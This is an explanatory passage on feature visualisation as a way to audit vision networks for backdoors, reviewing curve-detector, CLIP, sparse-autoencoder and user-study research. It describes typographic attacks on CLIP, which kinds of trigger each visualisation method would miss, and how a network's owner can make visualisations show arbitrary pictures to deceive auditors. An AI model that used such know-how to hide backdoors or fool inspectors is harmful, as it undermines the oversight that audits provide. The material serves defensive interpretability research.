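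The picture for each channel shows a curve at a particular angle, with contrasting colours on its two sides and short lines at right angles to it. The team had several possible explanations for these lines but no clear favourite. One was that many curves in photographs have such lines, like the markings around a clock face. Every picture still showed a curve when the team added the diversity term.

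The team took the pictures as evidence that curves cause these channels to activate. However, a channel could respond to curves when it is highly active and to something else when it is moderately active. Cammarata and colleagues therefore divided the statement that these channels detect curves into four claims, which rest on different evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Curves cause the activation | Feature visualisation and attribution |
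| Radius, colour and texture matter little | Artificial curves |
| The channels have no important second role | Photographs at all levels of activation |
| Together they cover all angles | Rotated photographs |

### Checks with photographs and drawings

Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches of photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated channel 379. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" (more than 45 degrees off) and "unrelated". They matched the activations well, and the patches with the highest activations were curves like the one in the picture.

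However, the channel is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches that activate it weakly. When the team weighted each case by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They explained much of the rest as labelling errors, because attribution revealed faint curves in many of these patches. But they made the attribution images by multiplying the previous layer's activations by the channel's weights and then running feature visualisation on the result, so this evidence is not independent of the method it is meant to check.

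Next, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the channels. As that channel's activation fell, the channel for the next angle became active. The researchers concluded that the family of channels covers all angles, although their measurements with artificial curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones.

The artificial curves varied in angle and radius. The best raised a channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the channels responded to a wide range of radii and somewhat to straight edges at certain angles. When the team drew two straight lines that met at a corner, rounding it off raised the activation. The picture shows only one curve in one set of colours, so none of this tolerance is visible in it. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely perceptible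 changes in a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

Photographs from the dataset showed that channel 406 in mixed4a, one layer later, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. It had first seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles.

### Reading the weights and building a replacement

The remaining checks examined how the network computes its response to curves. *Zoom In* describes the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve channel in mixed3a to the mixed3b channel for the same angle. The positive weights form a curve, so the later channel is most active when the earlier one is active all along a curved path. The weights from channels for opposing curves are negative along that path.

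The team found no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, but they did not know the role of many small weights. *Zoom In* acknowledges that its arguments do not rule out activation by a rare second kind of input. A backdoor trigger would be such an input, since it almost never appears in ordinary photographs.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built replacement curve detectors by hand. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them chose values for about 50,000 weights without looking at the originals. The artificial channels responded to drawn curves much as the original channels did, across a range of angles and radii. But they could not handle varied colours and textures as the originals could, so the explanation used to build them left out some of what makes the real channels work on photographs.

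The team expected to spend a week on curve detectors but spent months, although they report that they understood the basics at first glance. In this case, they quickly got the right hypothesis from the picture, then used slower checks to establish its limits. Other researchers have tested with volunteers whether people can generally predict a unit's behaviour from its picture.

### Units that respond to an idea in several forms

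CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, matches pictures with captions, using one part to process the picture and another to process the text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the picture-processing part of several versions, mainly one based on an enlarged ResNet-50. They found units that respond to a person or idea in several forms. Unit 244 responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a GoogLeNet unit that responds to photographs of faces hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text. The name "multimodal neurons" comes from neuroscience, where a 2005 study had described human brain cells that respond to both the actress Halle Berry's face and her written name.

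Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the remaining 6%.

A single picture cannot easily show a photograph, a drawing and a word together. Ordinary optimisation tends to jumble them or show only one. The team therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They first trained a simple classifier to separate images of the theme from ordinary images, using the activations of an early layer. They then maximised

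f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where g(x) is the list of early activations for image x, f(g(x)) is the activation of the chosen unit, w is the list of the simple classifier's weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the usual objective. The second rewards early activations that fit the theme and also contribute to the unit's activation. A researcher has to choose the themes in advance, however, and may not think of the one that matters.

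For a unit that responds to South Africa, the optimisation produced an image containing the text "Imbewu". The team did not know the word, and learned that it was the name of a South African television drama. Ideally, feature visualisation would reveal an unknown backdoor trigger in the same way.

Another unit, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", shows that a picture of what activates a unit most can leave out what activates it less strongly. The team labelled more than 400 images that activated this unit to different degrees. The highest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of people in the image.

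### Written labels that mislead CLIP

If one unit responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", writing "$$$" on a photograph of something else might make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this kind of attack after the team discovered that the model used text to classify images. The researchers stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects, and CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.

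They then measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by printing a word at eight fixed places in each one. They found some of the words by inspecting units and others by trying out short class names. The success rates are for a simple classifier that used CLIP's activations:

| Printed text | Target class | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting units | 7.6% | 95.4% |
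| shark | Great white shark | Trying class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The printed word works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. Studying units had led the team to a correct prediction about the whole model. Feature visualisation was only one of the methods behind this result. The team first noticed the Spider-Man unit in dataset examples, and also tested which English words activated each unit.

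Shah objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, since the model had to choose a single caption for an image that contained both an apple and the word "iPod". A later note in the Alignment Newsletter reports that better-worded captions significantly reduce such errors. That remedy does not apply to the rates in the table, because the simple classifier did not use captions.

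Researchers have since found multimodal units in other kinds of model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) identified some in a transformer originally trained only on text. Changing their activations could remove a concept from the model's image captions, which is evidence that the units influence its output.

Inspecting units one at a time can also miss things the model recognises, as OpenAI illustrated in its announcement of the CLIP findings. The model could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the team searched for a San Francisco unit and did not find one. They suspected that the model represented the city as a direction in its activations, or as something more complicated.

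### Why some units respond to unrelated things

The standard example of a polysemantic unit is channel 55 of mixed4e, the GoogLeNet channel whose varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Goh and colleagues explain that the pictures contain a complete cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. This is evidence against the channel responding to something the animals and cars have in common, such as a resemblance between a cat's eyes and headlights. Dataset examples alone could not provide this evidence, because they would show cats and cars in either case.

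*Zoom In* traced how such mixtures can arise. The mixed4c channel that responds to cars responds to little else. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. The essay calls this superposition and suggests that it lets a layer represent more features than it has units. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. The features interfere little as long as they rarely occur together, as with dogs and cars.

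Units with more than one meaning complicate the search for a trigger. A picture of one unit may show mostly dogs even if the unit also helps represent something else. The connections are also harder to read. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

### How sparse autoencoders separate mixtures

The sparse autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns 768 activations into 8,192 features, most of them inactive for any given input, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations. If x is the list of activations, the reconstruction has the form

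x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant list. Training minimises

L = (reconstruction error) + λ × (average size of the feature strengths)

and a larger λ leads to fewer active features.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to cats and cars and one that responds to dogs and cars. The autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.71, 0.71) for cars. A photograph produces the activations (1.42, 1.42). The autoencoder can reconstruct them as 1.42 of "cat" plus 1.42 of "dog", with a total strength of 2.84, or as 2 of "car". The penalty is lower for the second, so the autoencoder uses the single car feature. The method relies on the same assumption as superposition. If the photograph showed a cat and a dog, the autoencoder would wrongly represent it as a car.

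A researcher can make a picture of feature i by optimising an image to increase fᵢ(x) instead of a unit's activation. The gradient passes back through the autoencoder and the network to the pixels. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same objective for language models, but searches for text instead of an image.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers of GoogLeNet. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and Gorton interpreted the features using feature visualisations and photographs from ten levels of activation. Channel 44 of conv2d1, which the 2020 *Overview* could not categorise, contributed to a feature for changes in brightness. A mixed3b channel that responded to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

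Gorton also found features for curves at several of the angles where the original family of curve detectors had gaps. The network represented these curves, but no single channel was devoted to them, so a catalogue with one picture per channel had missed them.

Gorton also examined a channel that responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split this channel into one feature for each angle and a third that still combined them. When Gorton raised the penalty on feature strengths, the combined feature weakened and the separate ones grew stronger. This suggests that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means that the features a researcher finds depend on the settings. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples. The autoencoders learned from ImageNet photographs, so they would be unlikely to have a separate feature for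 a trigger that never appears in those photographs.

### Testing the features by changing the network

Later work has extended sparse autoencoders to newer vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found evidence of meaningful features in every model it analysed, including image generators. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation should also hold up in controlled experiments on the model.

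In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) combined pictures with such experiments. The main network was a ResNet-18 adapted to ten ImageNet classes, and the autoencoder worked on the 512 activations just before the final class scores. The picture for one feature began as noise, developed circular shapes and ended with the texture of a golf ball.

To test whether a feature influenced the classification, Flovik changed the weights of the last layer:

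w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation j to class i, cⱼ is the feature's entry for that activation, and α sets the strength of the change. If cⱼ is 0.3 and α is 2, the weight shrinks to 40% of its original value. Suppressing the main feature for churches in this way reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes.

This is good evidence that the feature matters to the classification, but it is an easier test of whether mixed features can be separated. Most classes had one dominant feature this close to the output of a ten-class network, and a picture of that feature is almost a picture of the class. A feature that responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and old petrol pumps is more informative. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because the network had other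 evidence for churches. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, a link that no picture of the feature had suggested.

In a further test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classes shared more of their features. Flovik also retrained the autoencoder from different random starts. Suppressing a class's main feature had a consistent effect each time, but the features could vary, so an inspector who retrained the autoencoder might have different pictures to examine.

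## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from its picture

Cammarata and colleagues needed months to check what ten curve detectors respond to. Someone inspecting thousands of units would have to rely mostly on first impressions of the units' pictures. Three studies measured how reliable these impressions are by asking people to predict which images activate a unit.

### Choosing between two photographs

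*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first of these studies, on channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one among those that activated a channel most strongly and one among those that activated it least, and had to choose the one with the strong activation. The screen also showed reference images, usually nine with very high activation and nine with very low. These were either feature visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from ImageNet. After each choice, participants learned whether they were right.

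The team had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. To their surprise, people did better with them:

| Reference images | Correct with visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One high (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 82% means that they knew it in 64% of trials and guessed right in half of the rest. By the same calculation, they knew the answer in 84% of trials with photographs, but in only 30% with a single visualisation, and publications often print only one per unit. The score for eighteen visualisations was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while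 the score for photographs hardly changed, so 82% may be too high.

Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Photographs kept their advantage among people familiar with convolutional networks, who did no better than lay people, and for channels picked for their clear pictures. Scores for those channels were only slightly higher than for random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Published pictures are therefore probably not much more informative than average, even though researchers tend to print the attractive ones.

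Opinions of the visualisations varied widely. Some participants found them exhausting to interpret, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought. Channels with high scores tended to have pictures with clear shapes or parts of objects. For other channels, Borowski and colleagues could not explain how participants had found the right answer.

One objection is that the test favours photographs, because participants had to judge photographs. The team replied that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That reply is reasonable for most uses of a classifier, but less so for finding a backdoor, whose trigger may never occur in a natural image.

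### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A defender of feature visualisation could also argue that its strength is separating what causes an activation from what accompanies it. The same group designed a second study to test this after reviewers and audiences commented on the first.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who understood that a channel responds to snow would pick the copy where the square covered the skier rather than the slope.

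The study involved 323 online participants, with 50 in each of five conditions. They scored 68% with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference images. Three other kinds of reference image helped about as much, with scores of 66% to 67%: dataset examples, a mixture of dataset examples and visualisations, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The differences between the four kinds of reference image were not statistically significant.

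People could beat chance without any references because some parts of a photograph generally matter more than others. The team found that a person would score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, and the same by always choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area. The visualisations therefore added about five points to the score from a simple rule that uses no knowledge of the channel.

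Carelessness does not seem to explain the low scores. The first two authors, who had designed the task, did it themselves and scored at most six points higher than the online participants. Scores varied a lot between channels. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black but scored below chance on another. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size may not fit the part of the image that causes the activation. The visualisations might have proved more useful if the alteration had been more precise.

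### Nine models of different sizes

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may have less need to store several features in one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two photographs on nine models:

| Model | Reason for including it |
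|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million weights |
| ResNet-50 | Standard for comparison |
| WideResNet-50 | More channels per layer |
| DenseNet-201 | More layers |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional design with 89 million weights |
| ViT-B | Transformer |
| CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B | Training on 400 million images instead of about one million |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Training to resist adversarial examples |

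The study covered 84 randomly chosen units per model and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Of these answers, 76,000 passed the quality checks. With dataset examples, participants scored about 80% on every model. Participants scored no higher on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and somewhat lower on ConvNeXt-B and the transformers. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret.

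Feature visualisations were less helpful than dataset examples on all seven convolutional models. The team did not test them on the two transformers, because it had no method it considered sound for making them. With visualisations alone, scores tended to be lower for more accurate models. Visualisations of the robust ResNet-50 led to clearly better scores than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, perhaps because gradient ascent can exploit fewer noise patterns in a network that resists adversarial examples. Dataset examples were still far more helpful for the robust model.

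Weak optimisation is unlikely to explain why the visualisations were less informative. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the diversity term for each unit so that the visualisations activated it at least as strongly as the best photograph did.

In all of these trials, the two photographs were from the extremes of a unit's range. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the team also tried slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores with dataset examples dropped sharply, and scores with visualisations fell almost to chance. A picture of what activates a unit most apparently does little to help people predict even slightly weaker activations.

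When people saw dataset examples, their confident answers were more often right than their unsure ones for almost all of the models, but when they saw visualisations, this was true for at most two models. An inspector who feels sure about a visualisation may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who feels unsure.

### What the tasks leave out

The two tasks measure whether a person can learn enough from the reference images to choose between two photographs or parts of photographs. Suppose a unit in the network with the smiley backdoor responds to both frogs and the smiley sticker, and its visualisation contains both. A participant could pick the right photograph every time by looking for frogs, without noticing the sticker. Someone shown dataset examples could also get a perfect score, although none of the examples would contain the sticker.

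The advantage of photographs in these studies therefore does not apply when searching for a trigger that no available collection contains. The more relevant comparison is between visualisations and no reference images. Visualisations raised scores from about 50% to 82% on the easier task and from 60% to 68% on the harder one, so they contain information that people can use, though perhaps not much.

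In other ways, the tasks are easier than an inspector's job. Participants can choose between two images with only a partial idea of what the unit responds to, whereas an inspector has to describe an unknown trigger with no options to choose from. The researchers also chose the unit for each trial, while an inspector would have to find the relevant one among thousands. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit of GoogLeNet with volunteers would cost around $25,000. They also tested only single units, so the scores don't measure how well people can predict the behaviour of directions. Casper and colleagues later ran a more direct test, in which people tried to identify planted triggers.

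### MACO: fixing the strength of the waves

One response to these results is that the visualisations were poor and better ones would help people more. The 2017 recipe often fails on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to all 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer. The images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, which the team had not seen with older networks.

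Their remedy, MACO, optimises only the phases of the waves, meaning the positions of their stripes. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the calculation that adds the waves up into pixels, r is the fixed list of strengths and φ the list of phases. The team set r to the average strengths in ImageNet photographs. The computer adjusts φ to raise the unit's activation, while cropping the image at random and adding a little noise at each step.

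Phases alone can determine most of what a person recognises in an image. Consider a row of pixels made of two waves, one with strength 1 and another with strength ⅓ and a third of the wavelength. If the waves line up so that the brightness is sin t + ⅓ sin 3t, the row has broad bright bands with steep edges. If the shorter wave shifts by half its wavelength, the brightness is sin t − ⅓ sin 3t, and the bands become narrow peaks with gentle slopes, although the strengths haven't changed. MACO fixes the strengths, which prevents fine detail from building up until it hides the larger shapes.

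Fel and colleagues checked whether other classifiers could recognise their pictures. They made 500 class pictures each from a ResNet and two transformers and gave them to six other networks:

| Network pictured | MACO pictures recognised | 2017-style pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |

They also ran a version of the covering task, with 174 participants in the analysis. In a pilot, people scored 83% without reference images because one of the squares often covered only background. The team therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. In the main study, MACO pictures at least doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no pictures. If someone would be right 60% of the time without help, doubling the odds raises this to 75%. Pictures made with the 2017 method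 did not significantly improve results compared with no pictures.

This is better evidence than the recognition rates, because people used the pictures to predict what the network would do. However, all the units were class logits, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot". A participant who recognised broccoli in the picture could choose the copy in which the broccoli was visible. This is easier than working out what an unnamed unit in a middle layer responds to.

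### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. They optimise a new image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference images. The references are 50 photographs of a class when they picture that class, and the patches of photographs that most activate a unit when they picture a unit inside the network.

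The method compares activations by rank. Suppose a channel has three positions, with activations (3, 0, 1) in the new image and (2, 5, 0) in a reference image. The computer sorts the reference values and assigns the largest to the position with the largest activation in the new image, the next largest to the next, and so on. This gives a target of (5, 0, 2). The computer then minimises the average squared difference between the new image's activations and the target, which starts at (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. With several references, the computer averages their sorted values before assigning them.

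The procedure takes into account how often an activation occurs in an image, but not where. If each reference image shows one dog with two eyes, an image with twenty eyes has too many high activations in any channel that responds to eyes, so the error is large. This discourages the repeated patterns typical of ordinary feature visualisation.

Matching all activations would also copy things that don't affect the unit. For example, patches that activate an ear detector may also contain grass, which activates other channels. For units inside the network, the method therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an attribution that estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit.

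ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of VITAL's pictures of its classes, compared with 29% of MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, recognised 67% of VITAL's, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The 29% is surprisingly low given how many of MACO's pictures other networks recognised in the earlier tests by Fel and colleagues. The networks and settings differed, but a gap this large suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on who runs the competing method.

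Görgün and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of reference images, and then described other pictures in their own words. VITAL's pictures got many more high ratings than those from the other methods, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the true class name. Describing a picture without a list of options to choose from is closer to an inspector's job than the other tasks are. However, participants described only pictures of classes, not of units inside the network.

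The second study used the covering task with 42 people:

| Method | Class logits | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier method for classes only | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017-style method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These differences are small. The percentages for class logits are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO would be only three answers. The study covered four classes and nine inner units, and it had no comparison group that answered without pictures. The trials were probably also easy, since participants scored 87% on inner units with the 2017-style method, compared with 68% in the 2021 study.

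### EnergyDPS: steering a diffusion model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a diffusion model, a type of network that turns noise into a realistic image by removing some of the noise at each step. At every step, the diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like. Their method, EnergyDPS, feeds this prediction into the network under study, calculates the gradient of the chosen activation, and shifts the unfinished image slightly in the direction that increases the activation.

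The aim is to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βs(x))

where p(x) is how probable image x is according to the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose an ordinary image has probability 0.01 and activation 1, while an unusual one has probability 0.0001 and activation 6. Without steering (β = 0), the ordinary image is a hundred times more likely to appear. With β = 1, the two products are 0.027 and 0.040, so the unusual image is now more likely. The method can therefore favour rare images if they activate the unit strongly enough. But if p(x) is practically zero, no reasonable amount of steering will produce the image.

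The team tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by optimising its text prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on a prompt limits the method, since many features are hard to put into words. They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations and adjusted the methods to reach similar activation levels. Four people and two language models, without knowing which method had made the images, described what each set of four had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 to 4.

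The average human score was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS images were also slightly more consistent. However, the features had no known correct description and the raters did not have to predict activations, so all six could agree on a wrong description. An automatic measure of image quality also favoured EnergyDPS, but it does not measure whether an image explains the feature.

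### Whether clearer pictures are also more faithful

A picture is faithful if the things it shows are the things that activate the unit. The covering tasks are the best evidence that MACO and VITAL produce more faithful pictures than the 2017 method, because a clear but wrong picture should lead people to wrong predictions. But the tasks involve only natural images. They also can't show whether the network processes the pictures in the same way as photographs, which researchers have tested separately.

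Several results suggest that making a picture easier to recognise can make it less faithful to what the network responds to. When Fel and colleagues added random crops and noise to MACO, the pictures became more like real images of the class, but the class logit fell from 11.7 to about 5. When Görgün and colleagues used relevance scores to visualise "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed little more than the cap and its colour, which were apparently what ResNet-50 used. Leaving the scores out produced a whole mushroom, which people find easier to recognise, and the team normally did this for classes.

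They also tested the effect of wrong references by mixing in 20 photographs from other classes. CLIP then recognised 47% of the pictures instead of 67%, although ResNet-50 still recognised nearly all of them. What a person sees in a VITAL picture therefore depends strongly on the reference images as well as the network.

This matters a great deal for backdoors. None of the three teams tested a backdoored network, but the way the methods work suggests what each would miss:

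| Method | What real images determine | Triggers it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | The strength of each wave | Patterns with an unnatural mix of frequencies |
| VITAL | The typical activations in each channel | Anything absent from the reference images |
| EnergyDPS | Which images are likely at all | Anything very unlike a natural image |

MACO cannot produce a picture of one bright pixel on a plain background, such as the single-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues used. That picture contains all frequencies at equal strength, but MACO fixes their strengths to match those in photographs, where high frequencies are much weaker. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that a picture may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature.

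VITAL seems the least suitable of the three for finding an unknown trigger. If an inspector visualises the class "bullfrog" using clean photographs of bullfrogs, the method optimises the image to match the activations those photographs produce. A smiley sticker would add activations that the photographs lack, so the optimisation would tend to remove it, leaving a convincing bullfrog with no hint of the backdoor. The result might be different if the photographs came from the attacker's altered training data, but then the inspector could find the sticker by looking through them.

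EnergyDPS might do better with a smiley trigger, since photographs sometimes contain stickers and cartoon faces. It would probably fail with a trigger that looks like faint static. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. An inspector could run a method with a weak prior alongside one with a strong prior and look for anything that appears only in the noisier picture, but would then have to interpret the kind of image that people found hard to understand.

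## Reliability tests: why a visualisation can misdescribe a unit

A visualisation can be wrong about a unit even when people read the picture correctly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same picture and still behave differently on the inputs that matter. They looked for such cases in networks they had altered and in an ordinary GoogLeNet, and also studied the problem theoretically.

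### Networks altered by their owner

Someone with full control of a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures, but it still classifies photographs almost exactly as before. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation, which other researchers had proposed as an auditing tool, is not reliable for an auditor who did not train the network. Looking at dataset examples as well does not fully solve the problem, because the network's owner can manipulate those too.

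They concede that an auditor who knows about a particular alteration could easily develop a way to detect it. The owner could then change the alteration, and the cycle would repeat, as it does with adversarial attacks and defences. They also note that most developers don't intend to deceive anyone. A backdoor, however, involves an attacker by definition, and the threat depends on the attacker's access. A supplier who trains and delivers the network can edit the finished version, but someone who only slips altered images into the training set cannot.

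### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

The team's next test involved no tampering. A good visualisation for "cat" should contain features such as paws and fur, so it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. If it raises the cat logit through other units, it reveals little about how the network recognises real cats.

Geirhos and colleagues tested class logits, because it is clear what each of them should respond to. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten pictures of each with the 2017 method, and ran these through GoogLeNet along with photographs that the network classified correctly. In each layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation:

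ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of activations and dᵢ is the difference between activation i's ranks in the two lists. Suppose four neurons have activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 for a photograph and 4, 6, 1 and 0 for a visualisation. The first two neurons swap ranks, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

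Even photographs of different classes have something in common, so the team rescaled the result:

score = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

where ρ_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, ρ_same compares photographs within a class, and ρ_diff compares photographs from different classes. If these are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.40, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

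The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a picture for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The team compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because the full calculation would have taken about 1,800 years.

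An ordinary change of subject or source is not enough to explain the low scores. To test whether any unfamiliar image would get a low score, the team repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs.

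The low scores are less clear evidence about the content of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have different edges and colours from a photograph, and are more concerned about the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the comparison treats the same channel at two positions as two separate activations, so a picture with the right features in unusual places, or with twenty copies of them, could get a low score.

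A visualisation with a high score can also misdescribe a unit. In an example from the paper, every photograph of a cow in the training data shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but mislead people into thinking the unit responds to cows.

A low score is not necessarily bad for someone looking for a trigger. If a picture for "bullfrog" consisted mostly of a smiley sticker, it would activate the units that the backdoor relies on, which may be quite different from the ones that photographs of bullfrogs activate. The picture would then get a low score because it revealed the backdoor.

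### What the most activating image can guarantee

A better method might produce pictures that the network processes normally, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could conclude from a perfect visualisation. They assume that a person knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. Real visualisations may provide less, since gradient ascent may find only a local maximum. The person then has to predict the unit's activation for any other input, either exactly, within some margin of error, or only by saying whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

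Always guessing the midpoint between a unit's maximum and minimum gives an error of at most half the unit's range. The main theorem states that for most kinds of unit, no way of interpreting the four facts is guaranteed to do better. For any unit of these kinds, there is another with the same four facts for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 illustrate this:

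f(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

g(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two functions can both increase all the way from 0 to 1, with one giving 0.01 at x = 0.5 and the other giving 0.99. A tiny neural network can compute either of them. Their "visualisations" are identical, with the highest activation at x = 1 and the lowest at x = 0, so someone who sees only these cannot know which value x = 0.5 gives. Any guess is off by at least 0.49 for one of the functions. The functions in the team's proof are flat in places, which lets their values differ by the full range.

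Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the person knows about the unit | Is reliable prediction possible? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even one trained in the usual way | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| It only increases or only decreases | No |
| It is convex, so its slope never decreases | No |
| Its output cannot change faster than a known limit | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the limit is low |
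| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No |
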